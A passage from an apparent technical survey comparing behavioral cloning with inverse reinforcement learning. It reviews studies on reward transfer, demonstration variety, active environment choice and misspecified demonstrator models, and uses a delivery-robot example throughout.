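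The modular and coupled approaches differ in how they handle estimation errors. Both solve Bellman equations, which require the value of an action to equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With real data, the solution for the source environment never satisfies its equation exactly, and the mismatch is called the residual. The modular approach freezes the inferred reward and uses it in the target problem, so the residual causes a proportional error in the target values. The coupled approach in effect adds a correction to the target equation that cancels this proportional error, and the residual's remaining effects shrink faster than the residual does. The correction does not remove errors in estimating the dynamics of either environment.

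Both approaches need data that cover the relevant states and actions. For the coupled approach, the target records must cover what the best target policy would do. The source demonstrations must cover it too, because the method uses the target problem to correct the source estimate. The guarantee would not apply if the best route in the second building passed through situations the operator never encountered in the first. The demonstrations must also cover the anchor's behavior.

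Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. They changed how patients responded to create the target environment, and also changed the discount factor and temperature. The learner had 25,000 target episodes and between 2,500 and 12,500 expert episodes. Coupling helped most when expert episodes were scarce. With 2,500 of them, the results were:

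| Target temperature | Value error, modular | Value error, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Value error is the average squared error in the estimated value of a state, and regret is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Coupling reduced value error by about 90 percent but regret by only 1 to 4 percent. One likely reason is that value error counts all 128 states equally, including those that patients rarely reach. At the lowest temperature, a measure that weights states and actions by how often they occur in the target data fell by only 41 percent. A policy also depends only on how the values of the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises them all equally doesn't change the policy.

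A more accurate reward also did not always lead to a better policy. At the lowest temperature, the squared error of the recovered reward was 18.6 for one variant of the coupled approach and 5.6 for the modular approach. The variant's regret was still 0.168, the same as for the main coupled method.

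## What have side-by-side tests of copying and reward inference found?

Neither copying nor reward inference consistently does better in side-by-side tests. Reward inference has done better in new environments when the true reward was simple, the learned reward had a form that could transfer to the new environment, and the learner could train a new policy there. Without that training, its advantage was much smaller. The two studies below that varied both the amount of demonstration data and the test setting do not suggest that learning from fewer demonstrations by itself makes a method unreliable.

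### Is a reward worth estimating?

A copied policy can be used directly, but an inferred reward must first be turned into a policy. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) asked when this extra step is worthwhile. They first compared error bounds. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, it loses at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)² in value, where R is the size of the largest reward. The bound for SCIRL, an IRL method built on a similar classifier, has a similar term multiplied by a constant that can exceed 1, plus a second term for errors in estimating features, so in these bounds estimating a reward only adds error.

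Their experiments gave a different answer. They generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions each, and recorded a single expert demonstration of 50 to 500 steps. They compared a cloning classifier with SCIRL and another IRL method. Both IRL methods used exact knowledge of the dynamics to turn their rewards into policies, while the classifier did not use this knowledge.

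Which method did better depended on the true reward. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, cloning did better as the demonstration got longer. When at most one pair in 50 had a reward, the IRL methods improved and cloning got slightly worse. When the reward depended only on the state, the IRL methods did better than cloning. A problem with 75 states and 8 actions would have 600 separate rewards in the first case, at most 12 in the second, and 75 in the third.

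Piot and colleagues suggest that when rewards are everywhere, a wrong action does little harm, because the next state offers similar rewards. IRL also has a lot to estimate in that case. When rewards are rare, one wrong action can keep the agent from reaching them. This fits the earlier theoretical result that reward inference needs fewer demonstrations than copying when the goal is simpler than the behavior.

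They then created 50 variants of each problem by changing the probabilities of each action's outcomes but not which outcomes were possible. The IRL methods computed new policies for the changed dynamics, while the cloned policy stayed the same. With a random reward for every pair, cloning was still the better choice. With the two simpler kinds of reward, both IRL methods eventually beat even a perfect copy of the original expert, so no amount of extra data from the original environment would have let cloning match them. These changes were fairly mild. For the delivery robot, they would be like a door sticking more often rather than the dock being moved.

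### Separating the goal from the route

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied reward inference to harder control tasks with neural networks. As in GAIL, their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a second network, called the discriminator. But AIRL gives the discriminator a specific form:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

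The developer keeps the function g as the reward. The function h is meant to absorb any potential-based shaping, and the developer discards it after training.

Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator cannot distinguish them, so D is one half everywhere and f equals the log-probability of the expert's action. If f could be any function of the state and action, it would only reflect which actions the expert preferred in the training environment.

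Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at the dock, with γ = 0.9 and no entropy term. Being at the dock is then worth 10, being one room away 9, and being two rooms away 8.1. From one room away, f is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for moving toward the dock and 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 for moving away. These scores penalize wrong moves but don't show that the dock is the goal. When f has two parts, h can take the values 10, 9 and 8.1, which leaves g equal to 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere.

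This works only if g doesn't take the action as an input, because otherwise g could include the shaping. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics connect the states closely enough, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior leads to the right behavior under any dynamics. The guarantee doesn't apply when the operator cares about the action itself, as in the corridor example.

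In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left in training and on the right in testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents using the GAIL policy or rewards that depended on actions took the old path, which was now blocked.

In another test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the body to face forward and crawled on the hind legs, scoring 130.3. The GAIL policy did not move forward and scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the AIRL policy's score.

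GAIL performed at least as well as AIRL in the original environment. With 50 demonstrations each and no change of setting, GAIL scored 1,358.7 on the ant and AIRL scored 1,238.6. That version of AIRL could use actions in its reward. Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's ant score to 1,089.3 and its score on a simulated running cheetah from 1,839.8 to 891.9. The restriction that helped the reward transfer could therefore lower scores in the training environment.

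In the ant test, AIRL also got to train a new policy on the disabled ant, while GAIL had to use its old one. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, because its discriminator ends up giving one half for every state and action. But retraining alone was not enough in a random problem with 16 states, where Fu and colleagues retrained policies on both kinds of AIRL reward under new dynamics. The state-only reward produced the best possible policy, while the state-action reward produced one only slightly better than random.

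### Ten demonstrations and no retraining

The MAGICAL benchmark tests policies without retraining. Toyer and colleagues designed eight tasks in which a robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace, for example pushing blocks into a region of the same color. People demonstrated each task from one fixed starting arrangement, and each training run used ten of their demonstrations.

Each task has up to seven test variants. They shift objects slightly, rearrange the layout, change colors, change shapes, change the number of blocks, alter friction and motor strength, or combine all of these. A score of 1 is perfect. Averaged over the tasks, the scores for five of the settings were:

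| Method | Original | Slight shift | New layout | New colors | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cloning, multitask | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cloning, fixed camera | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
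| GAIL, multitask | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

GAIL did better than cloning in every setting except new colors. The contrast was sharpest in a task where the robot had to find a duplicate of a given block. GAIL outscored cloning by 0.98 to 0.89 in the original setting and by 0.97 to 0.76 after a slight shift, but with new colors it scored 0.23 and cloning scored 0.60. GAIL learned more from the same number of demonstrations, helped by a million steps of practice in the original setting. Whether it was also more reliable than cloning in a changed setting depended on what had changed.

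Both methods failed badly when objects moved far. In one task, the agent drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started.

Augmentation, meaning training on randomly altered copies of the images, mainly helped with slight shifts. It raised cloning's score from 0.37 to 0.56 on slight shifts, but only from 0.12 to 0.14 on new layouts. Nearly all of cloning's benefit came from moving and rotating the images, and altering their colors did little, even when the test used new colors. Training on all the tasks together helped in a few cases but more often made no difference or did harm, perhaps because the policy used color to tell the tasks apart.

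In the task of driving into a colored region, GAIL handled new layouts better with the default view from the robot's position, but handled new colors better with a fixed camera. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the original setting with either view. With the robot's view, it scored 0.71 on new layouts and 0.40 on new colors. With the fixed camera, it scored 0.08 on new layouts and 0.95 on new colors. The two versions had the same demonstrations and performed equally well in training, so neither efficiency nor training performance could have predicted which would be more reliable.

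The robot's own view helped because the policy could turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. Policies that used the fixed camera often spun in place or got stuck in a corner.

MAGICAL does not show how well a reusable reward would work, because GAIL doesn't produce one. Toyer and colleagues also tried a feature-matching method like Abbeel and Ng's, but in the original setting it scored zero on every task except driving into the region, where it scored 0.51. They suspect its features caused the low scores, because the network that produced them was trained only on images of the expert's behavior and could not represent states far from the demonstrations.

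In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) found that none of five image-pretraining methods consistently improved on well-tuned augmentation across ten tasks from MAGICAL, Procgen and a set of simulated control problems. Pretraining had seemed a promising remedy because it had reduced the need for labeled data in image classification.

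Augmentation had mixed effects. In the Procgen game Fruitbot, it raised cloning's score from 11.4 to 18.3 on the training levels and from 2.2 to 13.7 on new levels. In Jumper, it lowered the score on new levels from 4.6 to 3.9.

GAIL beat cloning on most MAGICAL settings but did much worse than cloning on Procgen. With augmentation, it scored 3.3 on CoinRun's training levels and 3.4 on new ones, while cloning scored 8.1 and 6.7. GAIL's score stayed about the same on new levels only because it had never learned the game well.

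Chen and colleagues think pretraining may have picked up the wrong features. It tends to capture what stands out in an image, such as the background in CoinRun, while the right action can depend on a difference of a few degrees in heading. In their visualizations, images with similar expected rewards were close together, but images that called for the same action were not. Pretraining might therefore help more with learning rewards than with copying actions. The GAIL results don't support this idea, but they aren't a direct test, because GAIL's discriminator is not a true reward.

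### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated states

A learned reward can identify the right goal and still be of little use from a new starting position. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an agent that had to reach the center of a square, using four demonstrations that started in the corners. The paper compared several maximum-entropy IRL methods, the family that includes AIRL. These methods raise the reward where the expert went and lower it where the learner's own policy goes. With a flexible network, they produced an X of high reward along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low reward elsewhere, so an agent that started between the arms of the X had nothing to guide it.

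Their alternative, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the current reward.
2. Update the policy so that it earns more of this reward.
3. Measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
4. Calculate how a change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjust the reward to make this difference smaller.

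The optimization is *bilevel* because the problem of improving the policy is nested inside the problem of improving the reward. The policy explores many undemonstrated states as it learns, so the reward has to guide it there too. In the square, BC-IRL learned a smooth, bowl-shaped reward centered on the goal.

From new starting points, agents trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for a version of maximum-entropy IRL that used exact calculations. These figures come from only three runs per method, and AIRL's varied widely. When an obstacle blocked the way, BC-IRL did only slightly better than the exact method (0.79 against 0.83).

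With three times as much practice, AIRL's agent also got close to the center, at 0.08. Its reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the peak was hard to find. More practice can solve that problem, but it would not help a robot whose reward peaks at the exit.

### How much of the advantage comes from retraining?

Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 centimeters of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20-centimeter sides. The test targets came from larger cubes, the largest with 55-centimeter sides, so only about 5 percent of its volume was familiar. The success rates, in percent, were:

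| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL, new policy trained on its reward | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| AIRL, new policy trained on its reward | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| BC-IRL, original policy | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| AIRL, original policy | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| GAIL, original policy | 88 | 58 | 37 |
| Cloning, original policy | 86 | 56 | 35 |

In the largest cube, BC-IRL's retrained policy succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for cloning. About two thirds of that gap came from retraining, since BC-IRL's original policy succeeded 48 percent of the time. The proportion was similar in the 40-centimeter cube. AIRL's original policy was barely better than cloning in either cube.

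How much retraining helps depends on how good the learned reward is. Retraining raised AIRL's success from 57 to 94 percent in the 40-centimeter cube but did not help in the largest cube, where most targets were far from any demonstration. This may also explain why AIRL did so well in Fu and colleagues' maze. They moved the wall but left the goal at the demonstrations' endpoint, where AIRL's reward was already high.

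Training the old policy further could even work worse than training a new one. When Szot and colleagues removed the familiar region from the 25-centimeter cube, new policies trained with AIRL's reward succeeded about 100 percent of the time. The old policy succeeded only 5 percent of the time after further training with the same reward.

Each retrained policy took another million steps of practice in the new setting. That is easy to do in a simulator, but a delivery robot would have to practice in the second building or have an accurate model of it. For a developer who can't provide either, the bottom four rows of the table are more relevant than the top two.

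*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a cloned policy that acts at random in unfamiliar states behaves almost meaninglessly when moved to a new environment. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that cloning from human recordings has solved tasks that competing reinforcement learning methods could not. It recommends looking for the causes of failures in data coverage, training choices and the change of setting, instead of assuming that copying itself is to blame.

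### Changing the demonstrations and the setting together

Two of these studies varied both the amount of demonstration data and the setting. Piot and colleagues did so with the length of a single demonstration, and Szot and colleagues with the number of demonstrations for the robot arm. The second study gave these success rates, in percent, for policies trained on each reward:

| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, original | BC-IRL, 40 cm | BC-IRL, 55 cm | AIRL, original | AIRL, 40 cm | AIRL, 55 cm |
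|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 100 | 69 | 97 | 84 | 42 |
| 25 | 99 | 99 | 56 | 95 | 84 | 48 |
| 50 | 96 | 91 | 70 | 96 | 88 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 96 | 93 | 38 |

(Szot and colleagues report both 34 and 38 percent for AIRL with 100 demonstrations in the largest cube.)

BC-IRL and AIRL both succeeded almost every time in the original setting with only five demonstrations, so they were about equally sample-efficient on this task. But in the largest cube, with the same number of demonstrations, BC-IRL succeeded 69 percent of the time and AIRL 42 percent. The type of reward each method learned mattered more than the number of demonstrations. Increasing the number from 5 to 100 raised AIRL's success rate in the 40-centimeter cube by 9 percentage points but had no clear effect in the largest cube, where BC-IRL's results varied by 12 to 19 points between runs.

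The comparison left out cloning and GAIL. The extra demonstrations all came from the same small cube, so the comparison doesn't show whether more varied demonstrations would have helped.

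## Does the number of demonstrations matter more than their variety?

Variety matters more than number for performance in new settings, once each environment has a modest number of demonstrations. In experiments, spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more environments usually helped, while adding more demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. But the environments have to differ in ways that matter for the goal.

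### A few levels with the coin elsewhere

In an early example, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game, and the agents ran to the end of each level instead of going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. Those few levels helped because running to the end no longer earned the reward. The agents learned from reward, though, so the result may not hold for demonstrations.

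Suppose an operator records 1,000 trips for the delivery robot, and 20 of them are in the second building, where the dock and the exit are far apart. The rule "go to the exit" still fits 98 percent of the trips. A learner that has to fit every trip will drop the rule after a single trip in the second building, but one that tolerates a few errors may keep it.

### Choosing where the operator demonstrates

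A developer who suspects that the robot has confused the dock with the exit can send the operator to the second building. Usually the developer doesn't know which confusion to look for. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose:

1. Estimate how probable each possible reward is, given the demonstrations so far.
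2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest expected loss under these probabilities.
3. Ask the expert to demonstrate in the environment where even this policy has a high expected loss, choosing the highest.
4. Update the probabilities and repeat.

If the robot assigns equal probability to "dock" and "exit", its expected loss is zero in the first building, where one route serves both goals. In the second building, either route has an estimated 50% chance of failure, so the robot requests a demonstration there.

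Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze that contains three goals and some lava squares. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze would never reveal the other two. After seeing one demonstration in each of three mazes it chose, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava.

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much information a demonstration in each would add, which let them prove guarantees. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A demonstration is informative about a weight if changing that weight would noticeably change the expert's behavior.

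How informative an environment is depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know at first. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. Cycle through all the available environments until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. From then on, calculate how much another demonstration in each environment would add to what the learner already knows. Request one where the gain is greatest, update the estimate and repeat.

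The example of the two corridors shows how the second phase works. From trips in the first building, the robot can learn only d + w, the combined extra reward for corridor a and storeroom X. From trips in the building with the storerooms swapped, it can learn only d − w. After ten trips in the first building and one in the swapped building, the gain from another trip is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the swapped one, so the robot asks for a trip in the swapped building. In a third building, where each corridor leads to the same storeroom as in the first building 95 percent of the time, the gain is about 0.09, slightly less than from another trip in the first, even though the third building is new.

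### What more demonstrations can't fix

Earlier theorems established that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine a reward. Villin and colleagues worked out what happens with a limited number of demonstrations and a fixed list of environments. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss under any new dynamics P after N demonstrations is at most about:

d\*d_U / N + g(P)B²

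d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d\* is a related number that also reflects how random the expert and the environments are. This term shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

The other term doesn't depend on N. B caps the size of the reward weights, and g(P) measures how strongly the best behavior under P depends on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. If the operator can demonstrate only in the first building, g(P) is positive for the swapped building. Adding that building to the list reduces g(P) to zero. Choosing environments well from the list shrinks only the term with N, so the developer still has to put the right environments on the list.

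A longer list makes the cycling phase longer but doesn't otherwise weaken the guarantee. A learner that only cycles can waste many demonstrations on a long list. If 99 of 100 buildings are near-copies of one another, it uses 99 percent of its demonstrations on them.

The result also applies when switching environments is expensive. The operator can record several trips per visit, and up to a threshold number per visit, only the total number of trips matters. Beyond that threshold, extra trips on the same visit do not improve the guarantee.

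### A hundred demonstrations, a thousand new environments

Villin and colleagues tested the algorithm on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations. Some learners could use ten environments, while others had to stay in one of the ten. The researchers then measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

They built two kinds of varied set. In "uniformly diverse" sets, the aim was for rewards to transfer about equally badly between any two environments. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments had much more in common than others. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100:

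| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (one policy, several environments) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

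The number of demonstrations was the same in every row. In the uniformly diverse sets, cycling through ten environments instead of staying in one reduced the reward inference loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing environments actively added little. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, cycling reduced the loss only from 24.36 to 19.59, while active choice reduced it to 12.63.

The proof requires the cycling phase, but the best results came from skipping it. Villin and colleagues could not calculate how long the phase should last, so they set it to a third of the demonstrations. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, this raised the loss on the listed environments by about 15 percent compared with no cycling.

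Reward inference from one environment did worse than cloning in both kinds of set, even though only reward inference could compute a new policy for each new environment. One likely reason is that every state-action pair had its own random reward, so the goal was no simpler than the behavior. Piot and colleagues had also found that cloning did better under that condition. Planning can also hurt performance when demonstrations leave part of the reward undetermined, because the new policy may pursue rewards that the learner assigned arbitrarily.

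Variety didn't always help imitation. RIME, which imitates experts from several environments with a single policy, did much better than cloning in the uniformly diverse sets but worse in the arbitrarily diverse ones. The two methods also differ in other ways, so variety may not be the only cause of these results.

It is also unclear how varied the sets were. Villin and colleagues report the average second principal angle, which the earlier transfer theorems used to measure the difference between environments. It was about 2 degrees for the uniformly diverse sets and 33 degrees for the arbitrarily diverse ones, yet rewards learned from the uniformly diverse sets transferred better. Because the angle compares environments two at a time, it may be a poor measure of what can be learned from ten together.

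### Learning from mazes with no solution

In another experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. When it chose actively from the start, its worst-case loss was as low after 20 demonstrations as it was after 100 with cycling. Active choice with a cycling phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues measured this loss on the same 100 mazes, so the fivefold saving is evidence of sample efficiency, not of reliability in new mazes.

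The active learner often requested mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which revealed that all the reachable cells were equally rewarding. A human operator might stop instead, and a learner that expected random wandering could misread this as a preference for the cell where the operator stopped. Environment design would tend to avoid such mazes, because no policy can do better than another in them.

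In the random environments, choosing every environment before any demonstrations worked nearly as well as choosing along the way. The best version had a loss of 12.64 in the arbitrarily diverse case. In the mazes, however, choosing in advance did worse than cycling.

These are all small problems in which the learner can list every state and compute the best policy for each environment. The theory also requires linear rewards and an expert whose randomness follows a known formula. Villin and colleagues suggest extending the method to neural networks by using the last hidden layer as the features, but leave this to future work.

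### Asking about situations that haven't happened

The developer can ask the operator about the second building even if it doesn't exist yet. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for generating hypothetical behavior and having a person label each step good, unsafe or neutral. The paper's example is a runaway trolley that will hit several people unless someone diverts it toward one person. If one track is empty in most of the training situations, a person who wants to save the most lives will label those situations the same way as a person who refuses to cause harm. Asking about a case with people on both tracks shows which of these views the person holds.

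The system first explores at random, without a person involved, to learn how the environment works. It then generates four kinds of behavior to ask about:

- behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- behavior that the model scores highly, in case the model is wrong
- behavior that the model scores as very bad, to learn what is unsafe
- behavior unlike anything the person has labeled so far

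In tests with simulated users, the learned rewards led to at least twice the final performance of earlier methods in new environments. On a navigation task, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with the earlier methods failed 75 percent of the time.

The new environments differed only in their starting states, so these tests don't cover changed dynamics. The users also gave labels instead of demonstrations, which makes the number of queries hard to compare with a number of trips. The method also favors questions about situations that look realistic based on what it learned in the training environment. If the dock was always beside the exit in training, the method may rarely generate questions about what to do when they are apart. Reddy and colleagues can weaken this preference, but the situations it generates may then make no sense to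 the person labeling them.

### More rooms, or more tries in each room?

The largest direct test of variety against quantity used cloning on a real robot arm. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran the resulting policies more than 15,000 times. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, pour from it into a mug and put the bottle down on a coaster.

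For one experiment, people demonstrated this task in 32 environments, each with a different bottle. The researchers trained policies on subsets of these environment-object pairs, with varying numbers of demonstrations from each. They tested every policy in eight new environments with new bottles. Their raw scores, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and arranged by total number of demonstrations, are:

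| Demonstrations in total | 2 pairs | 4 pairs | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| About 460 | – | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| About 910 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| About 1,820 | – | – | – | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| About 3,650 | – | – | – | – | 0.88 |

With about 230 demonstrations, increasing the number of pairs from two to eight raised the score from 0.16 to 0.69. Increasing it to 32 lowered the score to 0.58, probably because each pair then had only about seven demonstrations. On a second task, placing a computer mouse on its pad, 16 pairs gave the best score for a similar number of demonstrations (0.82, compared with 0.15 for two pairs).

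Extra demonstrations helped only when there was enough variety. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations brought no improvement with eight pairs but raised the score from 0.58 to 0.84 with 32 pairs. This resembles the bound for reward inference, in which more demonstrations reduce the loss only to a level set by the environments. However, that theory doesn't apply to cloning.

Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations for each environment-object pair in tasks of similar difficulty. With 32 pairs, or about 1,600 demonstrations, their policies succeeded 85 to 92.5 percent of the time in new environments on four tasks. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power of the number of pairs, but each curve was fitted to only six points. They predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99, which extrapolates far beyond the data.

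The policies also depended heavily on pretraining. A policy trained on half of the demonstrations from all 32 pairs scored 0.90 on the pouring task when its vision network was pretrained, and 0.03 when the network was trained from scratch. Varied demonstrations were therefore of little use without pretraining on images.

### Variety of what?

Even 32 environments can leave a goal ambiguous. In the pouring task, the coaster was always red and about 10 centimeters to the right of the mug. A policy that learned to put the bottle down at that distance and direction from the mug would have scored as well as one that learned to find the coaster. A single kitchen with the coaster on the left could distinguish the two policies, even though a thousand more kitchens with the original arrangement would not.

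*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared varying the scenes in training with varying the objects. Training in more scenes with a single object raised performance in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method, but the gain did not carry over to unseen objects. When the number of training tasks was fixed at eight, varying the scenes was better by 6.6 points for unseen scenes, and varying the objects was better by 9.4 points for unseen objects.

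In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained versions of a robot model on three equally large samples from a collection of a million demonstrations, then fine-tuned each version on the same target tasks. The version pretrained on a sample from all the tasks and scenes scored 0.46 on average, compared with 0.33 for a sample from a tenth of the scenes and 0.36 for a sample from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the target. In new environments with new objects, restricting the scenes lowered the score by 0.13 and restricting the tasks lowered it by 0.08. Quantity still mattered when variety was high, since increasing the number of varied demonstrations from 100,000 to a million raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.58.

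Other evidence is mixed. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a large video dataset for training robots, reviews several studies. In one, researchers trained the robot model π0.5 on data from 3 to 104 locations while keeping the number of samples fixed, and it generally performed better in unseen homes when trained on more locations. In another, which used 200,000 clips of human video, more variety in scenes, objects or interactions did not consistently help by itself.

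Variety among demonstrators can make learning harder. Shi and colleagues found that a task was harder to learn when operators followed the same path at different speeds. Removing the differences in speed from the recordings, while keeping the differences in route, raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53. Using 2.5 times as much pretraining data had produced an equally large gain. *HubEgo-100K* also cites a 2021 study in which a robot trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill was less successful than one trained on 200 from a single experienced operator.

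## What if the demonstrator does not behave as the method assumes?

If the demonstrator does not behave as the method assumes, reward inference can mistake a habit or an error for a goal. The mistake is hard to notice in training, because the wrong goal may predict the demonstrator's behavior there as well as the right one does. Stronger assumptions let the method learn more from each demonstration. They can also make it less reliable, but only when they are wrong, and weaker assumptions are not always safer.

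### What an assumption buys

A *demonstrator model* is a rule for how goals produce behavior. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three that most IRL methods use:

- **Optimality.** The operator always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The operator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/β). Q(s,a) is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterward, and β is the temperature.
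- **Maximum causal entropy.** The operator maximizes reward plus β times entropy, as in the earlier identifiability theorems.

The last two describe a "noisily rational" operator, who makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often.

Suppose the learner knows that the operator prefers one of two corridors by 1 unit of reward, but not which one. If it assumes the operator is optimal, it can identify the preferred corridor from a single trip. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with a temperature of 1, each trip changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The learner is then 95 percent sure once the operator has taken one corridor three more times than the other, which takes about six trips on average. With an assumed temperature of 0.25, one trip is enough for 98 percent confidence. But if the real temperature is 1, the operator takes the less-preferred corridor on that first trip 27 percent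 of the time.

### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose the operator steers the robot from the mailroom to the dock. The direct route is 60 meters, and a route through a courtyard is 90 meters. The operator cares only about fast deliveries but takes the courtyard route on nine trips out of ten, a habit from the months when construction blocked the direct route.

The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with a temperature of 1. It subtracts 1 from a route's value for every 10 meters and adds an unknown bonus, s, for passing through the courtyard. The direct route is then worth −6 and the courtyard route −9 + s. To explain a 90 percent share, the courtyard route must be worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the direct one, so s is about 5.2. The learner has in effect inferred that the operator likes walking through the courtyard. Its prediction for this building is exactly right, and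 more trips would only make the estimate of s more precise.

Then new construction lengthens the courtyard route to 110 meters. Under the inferred reward, that route is worth −5.8, still slightly better than the shorter route's −6, so the robot drives an extra 50 meters on every delivery. In another building, it would go up to 52 meters out of its way to pass through a courtyard. A cloned policy might also repeat the detour in the first building, but nothing would lead it to seek out courtyards elsewhere.

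Transport researchers face this problem when they infer drivers' preferences from their routes. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict what drivers will do after a road closure or a new toll. They list habitual plans among the things that can violate the standard models' assumptions. They also find limited evidence on real interventions and on transfer between road networks.

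A demonstrator's limited foresight can mislead a learner in the same way. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that looks only four steps ahead, so it goes to a nearby reward without seeing a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself.

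### Why accurate predictions don't reveal the mistake

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) explain why it is hard to tell from training data that a learner has inferred the wrong values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys the work predicts 99 percent of their actions correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict every action, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99 percent. Choosing the more accurate learner would then mean choosing the wrong values. The difference matters if someone cancels the goal, because the first learner then predicts that the person will keep working, while the second predicts that they will stop.

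A learner makes similar errors when it is wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew may infer that they wanted a walk.

In a simulation, Steinhardt and Evans had a learner watch "Alice," who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed noisy optimality was very confident that Alice didn't care about the task. When Alice finished it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point. A learner that allowed for procrastination never became confident that Alice didn't care.

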